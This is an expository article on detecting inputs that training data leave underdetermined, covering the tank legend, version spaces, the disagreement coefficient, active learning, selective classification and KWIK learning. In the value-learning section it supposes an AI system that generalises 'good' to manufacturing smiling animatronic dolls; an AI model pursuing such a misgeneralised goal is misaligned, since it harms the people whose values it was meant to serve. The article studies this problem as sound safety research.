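# Detecting inputs that the training data does not settle: ambiguity in machine-learning classification

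## What it means for the training data to leave a classification open

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs with a tank and photographs without one. A training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces the labels people have given to a set of examples, and developers then apply that rule to new inputs. Many rules can reproduce the same labels but disagree about an input outside the set, and a perfect score on the training examples does not show which rule is right. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, call the task of spotting such inputs *inductive ambiguity identification*.

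A standard illustration is the tank story that Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) tell in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. In their account, the US Army wanted a neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers that training sets) to recognise tanks half hidden among trees. Researchers photographed a wood with and without tanks, trained the network on some of the pictures, and found that it also sorted the held-back pictures correctly. Then they took new photographs, and the network failed completely. Someone eventually noticed that all the tank pictures had been taken on a sunny day and all the empty ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them.

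It very probably never happened. Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves call the story a legend and cite nothing for it. Jeff Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, found that Hubert Dreyfus printed almost the same passage in a book that year and dropped the word "legend". Later tellings swap the weather, the country and the decade. In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, cited the 1992 article for a version in which the network had to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, which is not the task the article describes. (They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, an organisation that studies how to make very capable AI systems safe.)

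The fullest investigation, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, traces the story to a remark that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled making from the audience at a talk on tank detection in the early 1960s. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. The talk was probably about research by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall. Their 1964 paper reports no such failure, and an earlier report from Kanal's group describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images.

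In one real case, Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and a map of the pixels that drove the classifier's answers showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. In a fisheries competition, the boat in the photograph indicated the species of fish. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* nevertheless argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger, since developers now routinely brighten and darken training images at random, and classifiers moved to a new collection of pictures usually get worse without becoming useless. In one 2011 comparison, which did not use neural networks, a car recogniser's score fell from 57% to 36%. This is a fair objection about how often the failure occurs, but the logic of the story still holds, and a toy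 version makes it exact.

### Four kinds of picture

Suppose pictures differ only in whether they show a tank and whether they show sun, so there are four kinds of picture. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that gives every possible input a label or, in richer settings, a probability for each label. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all hypotheses a learner can consider. With two labels, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four kinds of picture, and for now the class contains all of them.

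The training set holds only sunny tanks, labelled positive, and cloudy forests, labelled negative. The sunny tanks rule out half of the 16 hypotheses, and the cloudy forests rule out half of the 8 that are left. The remaining 4 hypotheses form the *version space*, the set of hypotheses in the class that agree with all the training labels.

| Surviving rule: "positive if the picture shows..." | Sunny tank (seen) | Cloudy forest (seen) | Cloudy tank (unseen) | Sunny forest (unseen) |
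|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tank | + | − | + | − |
| sun | + | − | − | + |
| a tank and sun | + | − | − | − |
| a tank or sun | + | − | + | + |

Two of the four rules label the cloudy tank positive and two label it negative, and the sunny forest is also split two to two. Both are *underdetermined inputs*, meaning that hypotheses that fit the training data about equally well give them different labels. The fit need only be about equal because real training sets contain mistakes and developers seldom insist on a perfect fit. If a person now labels a cloudy tank positive, only "a tank" and "a tank or sun" still fit. These two rules disagree on the sunny forest, which a second label would settle.

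The vote splits evenly on every unseen input whenever the class contains every possible labelling, because each hypothesis that fits the training data can be paired with another that differs from it only on that input. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* describes a learner that must work out which days are good for tennis from the sky (three values), temperature, humidity and wind (two values each). That makes 24 kinds of day. Three labelled days leave 21 kinds unlabelled, so 2²¹, or 2,097,152, labellings fit the data. A system that asked for help whenever these labellings disagreed would ask about all 21 kinds.

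Learning therefore needs a smaller class, or some preference among its members. Suppose the tennis learner can consider only rules that require a particular value for some of the attributes and ignore the others. There are 108 such rules, and 6 of them fit the same three days. All 6 reject a cold, rainy day with normal humidity, though the training set contains no such day, but they give different answers for a warm, cloudy day. The smaller class may also leave out the correct rule, in which case the rules that fit can all agree on a wrong answer.

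Dreyfus and Dreyfus made the same observation about neural networks. They wrote that even tens of thousands of training cases do not determine a network's parameters, so two networks with different starting values can agree on every training case but differ completely on new ones. They concluded that there was little reason to trust any particular network. That conclusion has not held up well for neural networks in general, but the observation behind it is sound.

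Ordinary testing misses this problem. The weather rule passed because the held-back photographs came from the same two days as the training photographs. It failed only under *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs seen in training and those met in use. Sometimes the classifier itself causes the shift. Taylor and colleagues imagine an enemy who learns of the tank detector and starts disguising its tanks, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter. Under distribution shift, a classifier needs an alternative to guessing. *Abstention* means declining to classify an input, usually so that a person can decide, and the *answer rate* is the share of inputs on which the classifier does not abstain.

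### Noise, novelty and attack

An input can be hard to classify without being underdetermined. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that half of all careful annotators see a tank in it and half see a bush. The well-fitting hypotheses may all assign probability one half to a person labeling it "tank", and a thousand more pictures like it would not change that probability. Such a photograph has a noisy label. By contrast, any annotator could label the cloudy tank at a glance, and a single label would eliminate half the version space. Uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data is called *aleatoric*, and uncertainty that better data would remove is called *epistemic*.

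An underdetermined input can look familiar, and an unfamiliar one can still have a settled label. A bright pink tank in the sun looks like nothing in the training set, yet all four surviving rules classify it as positive. The label of a cloudy tank is open, even though the picture combines a familiar object with familiar weather. A detector that only measured distance from the training pictures might well flag the pink tank and pass the cloudy one. Which inputs are open also depends on the class of rules the learner can consider. If that class included rules about colour, the pink tank would be open too.

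Research on novelty, called open-category classification, aims to build classifiers that output "I don't know" for inputs well outside their training set. *Ambiguity Detection* treats this problem as closely related to detecting ambiguity, and an input can be both novel and ambiguous. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk by Jessica Taylor, describes a cat detector trained on pictures of house cats and dogs. A wild cat is new to this detector, and the training labels may also not settle whether wild cats count as cats.

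Adversarial inputs come from deliberate search. In an example Taylor cites, a classifier correctly labelled a picture as a panda with 57% confidence. After researchers made a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels, it labelled the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence. A shortage of panda pictures does not explain the error, and a person could still easily tell what the animal was. Taylor treats the example as part of a separate problem, odd cases that satisfy a classifier's learned concept. A test for disagreement would catch the altered picture if rival models disagreed about it, as they may, but an attacker with access to those models can look for a change that makes them all misclassify it.

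### From human values to tanks

The alignment literature came to this problem while working on a much more ambitious one. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI drafted a research agenda for systems more intelligent than people, later revised as the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. Since nobody can write down everything humans care about, they considered *value learning*, in which a system infers what to pursue from examples of outcomes that people have labelled good or bad. If the training set contains many happy people labelled good and many suffering people labelled bad, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things displaying happiness are good. A system that acts on this rule might manufacture cheap animatronic dolls with smiles. Like the cloudy tank, the dolls are a case that the training data leave open. Soares and Fallenstein asked how a system could find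 the dimensions its training data do not cover, and how it could generate questions that resemble earlier examples but differ along those dimensions.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explains why more careful data collection would not be enough. The people assembling the examples would have to think of including smiling dolls labelled worthless, and the most important omissions are the ones too obvious for anyone to think of. The system therefore has to notice them. But Soares also points out that no training set covers an enormous number of dimensions, nearly all of them trivial. A system might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and differences in elevation, and ask whether the human-shaped things need brains only long after the programmers had lost interest.

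This is a serious difficulty for any method that only counts disagreements. The labels may support "people are happy when it is calm" and "people are happy when they have brains" equally well, so something besides the labels has to rank them. Soares suggested studying how humans learn concepts from a handful of examples, or finding some compact criterion for which ambiguities count. He also noted that a system with a good model of people might already be able to work out that they care more about having brains than about whether there is a breeze. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later argued similarly that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say when shown two proposed classifications, so the open question is whether the system is motivated to ask.

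Christiano was commenting on Arbital's *inductive ambiguity*, a page by Eliezer Yudkowsky for an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas. Yudkowsky argues that the intended concept may be much more complex than the simplest one that fits the training data. Learning algorithms generally favour simple rules, with good reason, but in the tank photographs the simplest rule by far is brightness. A learner that puts nearly all its confidence in the simplest rule will give "tank" almost no weight.

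Querying the user does not help if the queries only refine the wrong concept. Yudkowsky imagines a system that classifies images as tanks by their brightness and then, as query-learning algorithms usually do, tries to locate the boundary precisely. It shows the user random fields of pixels at intermediate light levels. The user, not understanding what is going on, labels them all "not tanks", and the system learns that a tank requires fairly strong sunshine. Yudkowsky wants a system that detects when the user could plausibly have meant more than one thing, even if one of those things is much simpler than the others.

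In 2016, Taylor and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, described the problem for ordinary classifiers. They put it first among eight research topics, credited Soares and Fallenstein with the name, and noted that other researchers were studying the same technical challenge as "robustness to distributional change". Later work has given the problem other names. AXRP's podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses how an AI might extend a concept such as "hot dog" to a combination of sausage and bread it has not seen before. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, still lists as a concern that a model may do well on its training objective but act unsafely once the inputs shift.

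Taylor and colleagues set three demands for a solution. First, it should catch the cases that matter, and they had in mind guarantees as strong as no significant mistakes after some initial period. A classifier that always abstained would meet this demand but be useless, so they also required it to query the user "only when necessary", which rules out the weeks of questions about the wind in Soares's example. Third, it should work on inputs unlike the training data. Most of the mathematics available to them covered either very simple hypothesis classes or new inputs drawn independently from the same source as the training examples. The second kind of guarantee would not apply to a detector trained only on sunny tanks and cloudy forests if it then had to classify tanks on an overcast day.

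## Measuring disagreement among all the rules that fit the data

In the simplest account, an input is ambiguous exactly when two members of the version space give it different labels. A program can, in principle, apply this test to any input before anyone knows the right answer. Researchers have also spent more than thirty years developing theory about how many labels a learner needs before the disagreement disappears.

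That theory developed in *active learning*, the branch of machine learning in which the learner reduces labeling work by choosing which examples a person should label. Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, gives the example of sorting web pages into news and everything else. A crawler can collect millions of pages quickly, but a person has to read a page to label it. That reading is wasted if the labels already collected determine the page's category. The learner should therefore request labels only for pages whose category is still undetermined, so a method for saving labels this way is also a method for finding underdetermined inputs.

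### Distance, balls and the disagreement coefficient

Suppose inputs arrive at random from a fixed source, and write P for probability under that source. The *distance* between two hypotheses h and g is the probability that they label a random input differently:

d(h, g) = P(h(x) ≠ g(x))

Two rules at distance 0.02 disagree about one input in fifty. They may be written very differently, since the distance depends only on their answers to inputs that the source produces. The *ball* of radius r around h, written B(h, r), is the set of hypotheses in the class within distance r of h.

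The *region of disagreement* of a set of hypotheses V, written DIS(V), is the set of inputs on which at least two members of V differ. Each member of the ball B(h, r) differs from h on at most a fraction r of the inputs. But different members can differ from h in different places, so the region of disagreement of the whole ball may be much larger than r. In 2007 the learning theorist Steve Hanneke introduced the *disagreement coefficient* to measure how much larger:

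θ(h) = the largest value of P(DIS(B(h, r))) / r over all r > 0

If the coefficient is 5, the hypotheses within distance 0.01 of h can between them dispute at most 5% of inputs.

The coefficient describes ambiguity near a given rule. Suppose h is the correct rule. A rule that often differs from h will probably contradict a training label before long, so after enough labels the rules that still fit the data are all close to h. The learner still does not know which of them is correct, and the coefficient converts their closeness to h into a share of inputs whose labels remain open. Taylor and colleagues therefore compare it to a notion of "local ambiguity".

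### Thresholds and intervals

Two small cases from Hanneke's *Activized Learning* (2011) show how much the coefficient can vary. In both, the inputs are numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1.

A threshold rule with cut-off z labels an input positive if it is at least z. Two threshold rules disagree only on the numbers between their cut-offs, so their distance is the gap between the cut-offs. The ball of radius r around the rule with cut-off z contains the rules with cut-offs from z − r to z + r. These rules disagree on the inputs in that interval, which has length 2r, so the ratio is 2r/r = 2. The ratio is smaller when r is large enough for the interval to extend past 0 or 1, so the coefficient is 2 for every threshold.

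An interval rule labels an input positive if it lies between a and b. Let w = b − a be the width of the interval, and take a radius r smaller than w. Moving the left end by s and the right end by t changes the labels of a fraction s + t of the inputs, so the ball contains every interval with s + t ≤ r. Either end can therefore move by up to r in either direction if the other stays fixed, so the rules in the ball disagree on every input within r of either end. For small r, these inputs have total length 4r, and the ratio is 4.

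Once r reaches w, the ball contains every interval that consists of a single point. Such an interval labels practically everything negative, so its distance from the original rule is w, wherever the point lies. For every input, one of these intervals labels it positive and the rest label it negative, so the region of disagreement is the whole line. Its probability is 1 and the ratio is 1/r, which is greatest at r = w. The coefficient is therefore the larger of 4 and 1/w.

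The coefficient is 4 for a concept that covers half the line, 100 for one that covers 1% of it, and 1,000 for one that covers 0.1%. Rare concepts take many labels to learn because, until a positive example turns up, the labels rule out only the intervals that contain a negative example, and a narrow interval could lie in any gap. Hanneke illustrates the same problem with rectangles in a plane. As long as every label is negative, each one removes only a single point from the region of disagreement, so the region's probability stays at 1 however many labels the learner collects.

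If a concept applies to one input in a thousand, a learner that samples at random needs about a thousand inputs, on average, to see a positive one. Until then, every new input counts as ambiguous. A person can end this phase by supplying one positive example. Every interval that still fits the data must then contain that example, so only inputs between it and the nearest negative on either side remain ambiguous.

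The problem also arises for rules that divide the surface of a sphere in p dimensions with a flat cut. *Activized Learning* bounds the coefficient for these rules by 4π√p divided by the share of inputs in the smaller class, so the bound grows as one class becomes rare.

A rich hypothesis class can cause the same trouble even when the concept is common. Suppose the rules in the class can label up to two intervals positive, but the correct rule uses only one. The spare interval can be arbitrarily narrow and lie anywhere, so the rules in the ball disagree about every point on the line, whatever the radius, and the coefficient is infinite. Similarly, if a class of photograph classifiers is flexible enough to make an exception of any single picture, it leaves the label of every new picture open, as the class of all possible labellings does. This seriously limits how useful the bare definition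 is for large neural networks.

### Asking only inside the region of disagreement

In 1994 David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner published the standard active learner of this kind, which researchers call CAL after their initials. It works as follows:

1. Start with the whole hypothesis class as the version space V.
2. Take the next unlabelled input x.
3. If two hypotheses in V disagree about x, ask a person for its label and delete every hypothesis that gives a different one.
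4. If all the hypotheses in V agree about x, accept their label and do not ask.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget of labels runs out, then return any hypothesis left in V.

Suppose the class contains thresholds and the correct cut-off is 0.4. The learner asks for the label of the first input, 0.7, and it is positive, so the cut-off must be 0.7 or lower. The learner doesn't need to ask about the next input, 0.9, because every remaining threshold labels it positive. It then asks about 0.25, which is negative, and 0.5, which is positive. After these three questions, the remaining thresholds disagree only on inputs between 0.25 and 0.5, so the learner can label three quarters of new inputs without asking.

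Step 4 is safe if the hypothesis class contains the correct hypothesis, an assumption called *realizability*, and the labels contain no mistakes. The correct hypothesis then always remains in V, so any label on which V is unanimous must be right.

The disagreement coefficient determines how many questions CAL asks. After m inputs, every survivor has matched the correct hypothesis on all m of them. Let d be the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. If d is finite, standard results place all the survivors, with high probability, within a distance of roughly (d log m)/m of the correct hypothesis. Their region of disagreement then has probability at most θ times that distance, which bounds the chance of a question about the next input. Adding up these chances over the first M inputs gives a total that grows like θd(log M)².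 To bring the error down to ε the learner needs to see on the order of 1/ε inputs, ignoring logarithms. *Activized Learning* gives the resulting bound as

number of labels = O(θ(ε) · log²(1/ε))

where θ(ε) is the coefficient computed only over radii larger than ε, and the O hides a constant that depends on the class.

A good learner given random labelled examples needs at most about d/ε of them. Cutting the target error from 0.1% to 0.0001% multiplies this bound by 1,000. If the coefficient is finite, the same cut multiplies the bound for CAL by only 4, because it doubles the logarithm, which is squared in that bound.

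The dependence on the coefficient is not an artifact of a loose proof. *Activized Learning* also shows that CAL, if its budget lasts, asks on average at least P(DIS(B(h, r)))/(2r) questions among the first 1/r inputs, where h is the correct hypothesis. For an interval of width 0.001 and r = 0.001, this is an average of at least 500 questions in the first 1,000 inputs.

Hanneke found a way to avoid many of these questions. His learner picks an input x₁ from the region of disagreement and divides the surviving rules into two groups according to the label they give it. If each group still contains rules very close to the correct one, any label that all the rules in either group give to another input is probably right, and the learner accepts it. Suppose the correct rule labels practically everything negative. The surviving rules that label x₁ positive are intervals around x₁, so they all label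 everything beyond the nearest known negatives as negative. In this case, a modified coefficient suited to this learner is 2, while the original coefficient is infinite.

This clearly helps someone who wants an accurate classifier from few labels, but it makes the learner worse at detecting every ambiguous input. If the correct rule were a narrow interval that the sample had missed, the learner could label the points inside it negative without requesting their labels, even though some of the surviving rules would label them positive.

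CAL also relies on perfect labels, because one wrong label can permanently eliminate the correct hypothesis. In 2006, Maria-Florina Balcan, Alina Beygelzimer and John Langford introduced an algorithm that tolerates noisy labels. Several later algorithms follow the same pattern, requesting labels only where the remaining plausible hypotheses disagree. But Matti Kääriäinen showed, also in 2006, that a guarantee based only on the overall noise rate can establish no more than a constant-factor reduction in labels compared with labelling randomly chosen examples.

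### Sampling a committee

An input falls in the region of disagreement even if a million of the rules that fit the data give it the same label and only one gives it a different label. Learning that input's label may eliminate only the one rule, whereas learning the label of an input on which the rules split evenly eliminates half of them. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) constructs a case in which any learner that requests labels for inputs chosen uniformly at random from the region needs far more labels than necessary.

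*Query by committee*, which Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, takes the size of the split into account. The learner draws two or more hypotheses at random from the version space and requests a label when they disagree. If a share p of the hypotheses in the version space labels an input positive, two independent draws disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is one half for an even split and about 2% for a split of 99 to 1. The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they disagree on a random input, so the learner requests labels less often as the remaining hypotheses become more similar.

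Sampling also avoids the need to check every member of the version space, although drawing a fair sample from a complicated one is hard. However, the committee can miss rare disagreement. If 1% of the hypotheses in the version space disagree with the rest on an input, a committee of two still agrees unanimously about 98 times in 100, and a committee of a hundred does so about 37 times in 100. Missing such an input does little harm when the goal is to save labels, but it could do a great deal of harm if the 1% includes the correct rule. Drawing hypotheses at random also requires a way to weight them, which the training labels do not supply.

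### Abstaining inside the region of disagreement

Often nobody is available to label a difficult input, but the classifier can still decline to answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the trade-off between how often a classifier answers and how often it errs. At one end, the classifier abstains exactly on the region of disagreement of its version space. If the correct hypothesis is in the class and the labels contain no mistakes, this classifier never errs on an input it answers. It answers with probability 1 − P(DIS(V)). No classifier can answer more often with the same guarantee, because on any further input some rule that fits the data would contradict its answer, and that rule could be the correct one.

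The answer rate depends on how many of the training examples are needed to determine the version space. With a thousand labelled examples of a threshold, only the largest negative and the smallest positive are needed. With a thousand negative examples of an interval and no positives, every example is needed, because each one rules out an interval that contains no other example. El-Yaniv and Wiener used the size of the smallest sufficient subset to analyse abstention. In *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014), Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv applied the same quantity to active learning. According to *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020), it sometimes gives tighter bounds on the region of disagreement than the disagreement coefficient does.

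Selective classification and active learning work well in the same cases. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) proves that three conditions are equivalent: a bounded disagreement coefficient, an abstention rate that shrinks quickly with more data, and an exponential saving in the labels needed for active learning.

Perfect labels are a strong requirement here too, and Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, relax it by requiring the classifier only to match the best hypothesis in the class, which may itself make mistakes. They show that, under a condition on the noise, the share of inputs the classifier must refuse still shrinks as labels accumulate, at a rate that depends on the disagreement coefficient. Their exact method requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest training errors,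 which is computationally hard in general, so they use an approximation.

### What the measurements miss in the tank example

The toy tank detector meets every assumption so far. Its class contains all 16 labellings of the four kinds of picture, so the correct rule is among them, and its labels are clean. Suppose half the training pictures show sunny tanks and half show cloudy forests. CAL queries one label for each of these two kinds, which leaves the four familiar rules, and then makes no more queries. The rules "tank" and "sun" differ only on cloudy tanks and sunny forests, which have probability zero under the training distribution, so the distance between them is zero. If the learner returns "sun", it meets its guarantee, because its expected error on pictures from the same source is zero.

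Now suppose that in use the two unseen combinations make up 10% of the pictures, 5% each, and the familiar kinds make up 45% each. The rules and the training labels stay the same, but the measurements change:

| Quantity | Training distribution | Distribution in use |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from "tank" to "sun" | 0 | 0.10 |
| Distance from "tank" to "tank and sun" | 0 | 0.05 |
| Distance from "tank" to "tank or sun" | 0 | 0.05 |
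| Probability of the region of disagreement of the four surviving rules | 0 | 0.10 |
| Largest ratio around "tank", four surviving rules only | 0 | 2 |
| Largest ratio around "tank", all 16 rules | 2 | 2.22 |

(Hanneke's formal definition of the coefficient raises any value below 1 to 1, which affects only the zero in the fifth row.)

The last row shows that the coefficient is a poor warning here. Under the training distribution, its value of 2 comes entirely from rules that mislabel a kind of picture the detector has already seen. A ball of radius 0.5 contains rules that get sunny tanks wrong and rules that get cloudy forests wrong, so the rules in it disagree on every picture, and 1/0.5 = 2. In use, they disagree on every picture at radius 0.45, so the coefficient rises only to 1/0.45, or about 2.22, even though a tenth of the pictures have become ambiguous. Restricting the coefficient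 to the four survivors does not help much, because it would still be 2 if the unseen pictures made up 1% of the total instead of 10%. The coefficient describes how quickly disagreement spreads as the ball grows. Predicting how many pictures the detector will flag requires the probability of the region of disagreement, measured on the pictures the detector will be given in use.

The coefficient also depends on the distribution in more recent work. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) defines distance as the fraction of points in a given dataset on which two hypotheses differ, so "tank" and "sun" would again be at distance zero in a dataset without cloudy tanks. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) brings the coefficient into reward learning, and its value there also depends on the hypothesis class and the data distribution.

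A developer can partly repair the measurement without new labels, because checking whether the surviving rules disagree about a picture does not require knowing what the picture shows. The algorithms in *Activized Learning* estimate the probability of the region where the rules disagree from unlabelled inputs alone. In a batch of 1,000 unlabelled pictures from the field, about 100 would fall in that region. Taylor and colleagues add that an active learner could pick the missing kind of picture out of a large unlabelled collection, or even synthesise it, and ask a person to label it. Either remedy works only if the learner can find the missing combination, and a batch collected this month may not represent next month's pictures.

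The region of disagreement, as a set of inputs, does not need this repair. It included cloudy tanks from the moment training ended, even though their probability was zero. A detector that keeps checking for disagreement in use will stop at the first cloudy tank it encounters. With the proportions in the table, it sees about 10 pictures on average before it reaches an unseen combination, and about 20 more before it reaches the other one. Labels for those two pictures resolve all the remaining disagreement. A detector that had settled on "sun" and stopped checking would mislabel a tenth of its pictures indefinitely.

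Similarly, under El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee, an answer on which all the surviving rules agree is right whatever the source of the inputs, because the correct rule is one of them. The answer rate does depend on the source. It is 100% on the training distribution and 90% in the example, and if an enemy sent tanks only on cloudy days, it would be zero until somebody labelled one of those tanks. KWIK learning, a framework for learners that must either answer correctly or admit that they do not know, avoids the dependence on probabilities by bounding the number of times the learner may abstain.

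## Answering only when every plausible rule agrees, and asking otherwise

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) designed the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework for learners whose behaviour determines which examples they see. In their example, an agent repeatedly crosses a network of roads and tries to find the route with the lowest cost. Each road has three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The agent knows the features but not the weights, and it observes a road's cost only by travelling along it. Of the three routes, the top one costs 12, the middle one 13 and the bottom one 14.

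Suppose the agent tries the middle route first. Each road on it has either features (1, 1, 1) and a cost of 3, or features (1, 0, 0) and a cost of 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these observations exactly and give the other two routes an estimated cost of 14 each. An agent that adopts those weights will take the middle route forever and never collect the observation that would correct it.

A more careful agent works out which costs its observations determine. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, because its features are the difference between those of two roads the agent has observed. The agent therefore knows, without trying the bottom route, that it costs 14. The top route contains roads with features (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the observed roads' features can produce, so the observations don't determine their cost. The agent tries one, finds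 that it is free, and takes the top route from then on.

### One bad answer loses

Li and colleagues turn this into a game between a learner and an environment:

1. Both sides know the hypothesis class, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ. The environment picks the correct hypothesis h* from the class, and it may pick whichever is worst for the learner.
2. The environment presents an input x. It may choose x in response to anything the learner has done so far.
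3. The learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know", written ⊥.
4. An answer must lie within ε of the correct value h*(x). One answer outside the tolerance loses the whole game.
5. If the learner says ⊥, it observes a label for x, which may be noisy. Play then returns to step 2.

The learner must keep its chance of losing below δ and output ⊥ fewer times than a fixed bound. The guarantee therefore still holds if the environment gives a tank detector a thousand images of tanks on sunny days and then one of a tank on a cloudy day. Taylor and colleagues cite this framework as a precedent for the guarantees they ask for.

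The correct value can itself be a probability. In the version Jessica Taylor presents in her talk for MIRI, the learner estimates the probability that a person would label a picture as a cat. It treats the picture as ambiguous if the models that have done well so far disagree about that probability by more than ε. The learner therefore does not need to ask about a blurred photograph that divides annotators evenly, as long as all those models put the probability near one half.

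### How many questions the guarantee costs

If the hypothesis class is finite and the labels contain no mistakes, a learner can succeed by following the same rule as CAL. It answers when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise says ⊥ and deletes those that the label contradicts. The learner asks only when at least two remaining hypotheses disagree, so each question deletes at least one. The correct hypothesis is never deleted, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions. Li and colleagues call this method the enumeration algorithm.

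In the tank example with all 16 labellings, the bound is 15, but the learner asks only four questions because each label halves the version space. It asks one for each kind of picture, so it has only memorised the answers. If the class contains only "tank", "sun", "tank and sun" and "tank or sun", the four rules agree on sunny tanks and cloudy forests, and the learner classifies both without any labels. It asks about the first cloudy tank and the first sunny forest, and then never asks again.

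A small class can save far more than this. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. The learner must predict from the list of people there whether a fight will break out. With 20 patrons there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm needs at most 379 questions.

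A learner can also need only a few questions when the class has infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose it must predict the distance from any point on a map to a hidden transmitter. Asking for the distance from one point places the transmitter on a circle around that point. Asking about a second point normally leaves two possible positions, where the two circles cross. The learner can now answer for every point on the line through the two points it asked about, because each point on that line is equally far from both positions. A third question, about a point off the line, settles the position. So a learner can be sure of its answer to a particular input without knowing which rule is correct.

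For weighted sums of d features without noise, like the road costs, d questions are enough, because each question concerns an input that is not a combination of earlier ones, and there can be only d of those. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies the same idea to language. Its system translates sentences into logical forms and answers only when every mapping consistent with its training examples gives the same translation. Infinitely many mappings may be consistent, but the system has to compare only two suitably chosen ones. If the correct mapping is in the class, every translation the system gives is right, even when an adversary picks the sentences. Precision is measured only on the answers given, so a system can reach 100% and still leave many sentences untranslated.

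Noise makes the guarantee much more expensive. To estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads, to within ε and with confidence 1 − δ, the learner needs

(1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ)

observations. For a tolerance of 0.05 and a failure probability of 1%, that is about 1,060 questions about one coin. For noisy weighted sums, the bound that Li and colleagues report grows like d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms. Doubling the number of features multiplies it by 8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 16.

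Some simple classes of rules can take many questions to learn, even without noise. One such class contains rules that require certain features to be present, such as "positive if features 2, 5 and 9 all appear". A learner that may make mistakes can guess "negative" whenever it is unsure, and with n features it will be wrong at most n + 1 times. Li and colleagues show that, for the same class, a KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2).

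Suppose there are 20 features and the correct rule requires all of them. The environment shows every input that has exactly 10 features. All of these inputs are negative, but each time, the rule that requires just those 10 features still fits the earlier labels and predicts a positive. The learner therefore has to ask about all 184,756 inputs, whereas the guessing learner would make at most 21 mistakes. With thresholds, a few labels settled most of the line when inputs arrived at random, but here the questions never end, because the environment can always pick a number between the largest known negative and the smallest known positive.

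Allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs to ask. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that may both make mistakes and say "don't know". It gives a general but slow algorithm for finite classes that minimises the number of don't-knows for a given number of allowed mistakes. As a rough example, suppose there are 10,000 hypotheses, and the learner finds out whenever it guesses wrong. It follows the majority if fewer than 100 of the remaining hypotheses dissent, and asks otherwise. Each question then eliminates at least 100 hypotheses, and a wrong guess leaves fewer than 100. The learner asks fewer than 200 questions in total, compared with a bound of 9,999 for a learner that may never be wrong. Allowing a mistake clearly makes sense for a spam filter, but not for a system in which a single mistake could be catastrophic.

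### When the correct rule is missing

The main objection to these guarantees is that they all assume realizability. Taylor says in the MIRI talk that a learner's hypotheses have to fit inside the learner, so none of them will fully describe the actual universe. She adds that the method works only for very simple classes, which makes the problem worse, since a class small enough to enumerate is more likely to leave out the truth.

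Suppose the tank detector's class of rules contains only "sun" and "tank and sun". Both rules label a cloudy tank negative, so the detector answers "no tank" without asking and is wrong. It asks about the first sunny forest without a tank, learns that the label is negative, and keeps only "tank and sun". It never asks again, and it misses every tank on a cloudy day.

With two possible labels, more questions of the same kind would not expose the error. The enumeration algorithm asks only when some of the remaining hypotheses predict positive and others predict negative, so at least one survives whatever the person replies. The learner therefore never runs out of hypotheses, which would show that its class was wrong. With numerical answers it sometimes can, because the label may match none of the predictions. But Li and colleagues' definition requires the limit on questions to hold even if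 the correct hypothesis is missing, although the answers need not then be accurate. When a KWIK learner answers without asking, this is therefore evidence that it knows the answer only if there is already reason to trust that its class contains the correct hypothesis.

An obvious remedy is to enlarge the class. Li and colleagues show how to merge several classes that each have a KWIK learner, if the labels are noiseless. The merged learner answers only when all the separate learners answer and agree. In their example, one learner assumes that the output is the distance from an unknown point on a line, and another assumes that it is a straight-line function of the input. After seeing that input 2 gives output 2 and input 8 gives output 4, the first predicts 3 for an input of 1, and the second predicts 5/3. Because they disagree, the merged learner asks for the output, which is 3, and discards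 the straight-line learner. Each extra class adds at most the questions its own learner needs and one more to discard it. Merging can therefore hedge between a few theories with few extra questions, but a designer still has to think of the right theory, and a learner whose class contains every labelling has to ask about everything.

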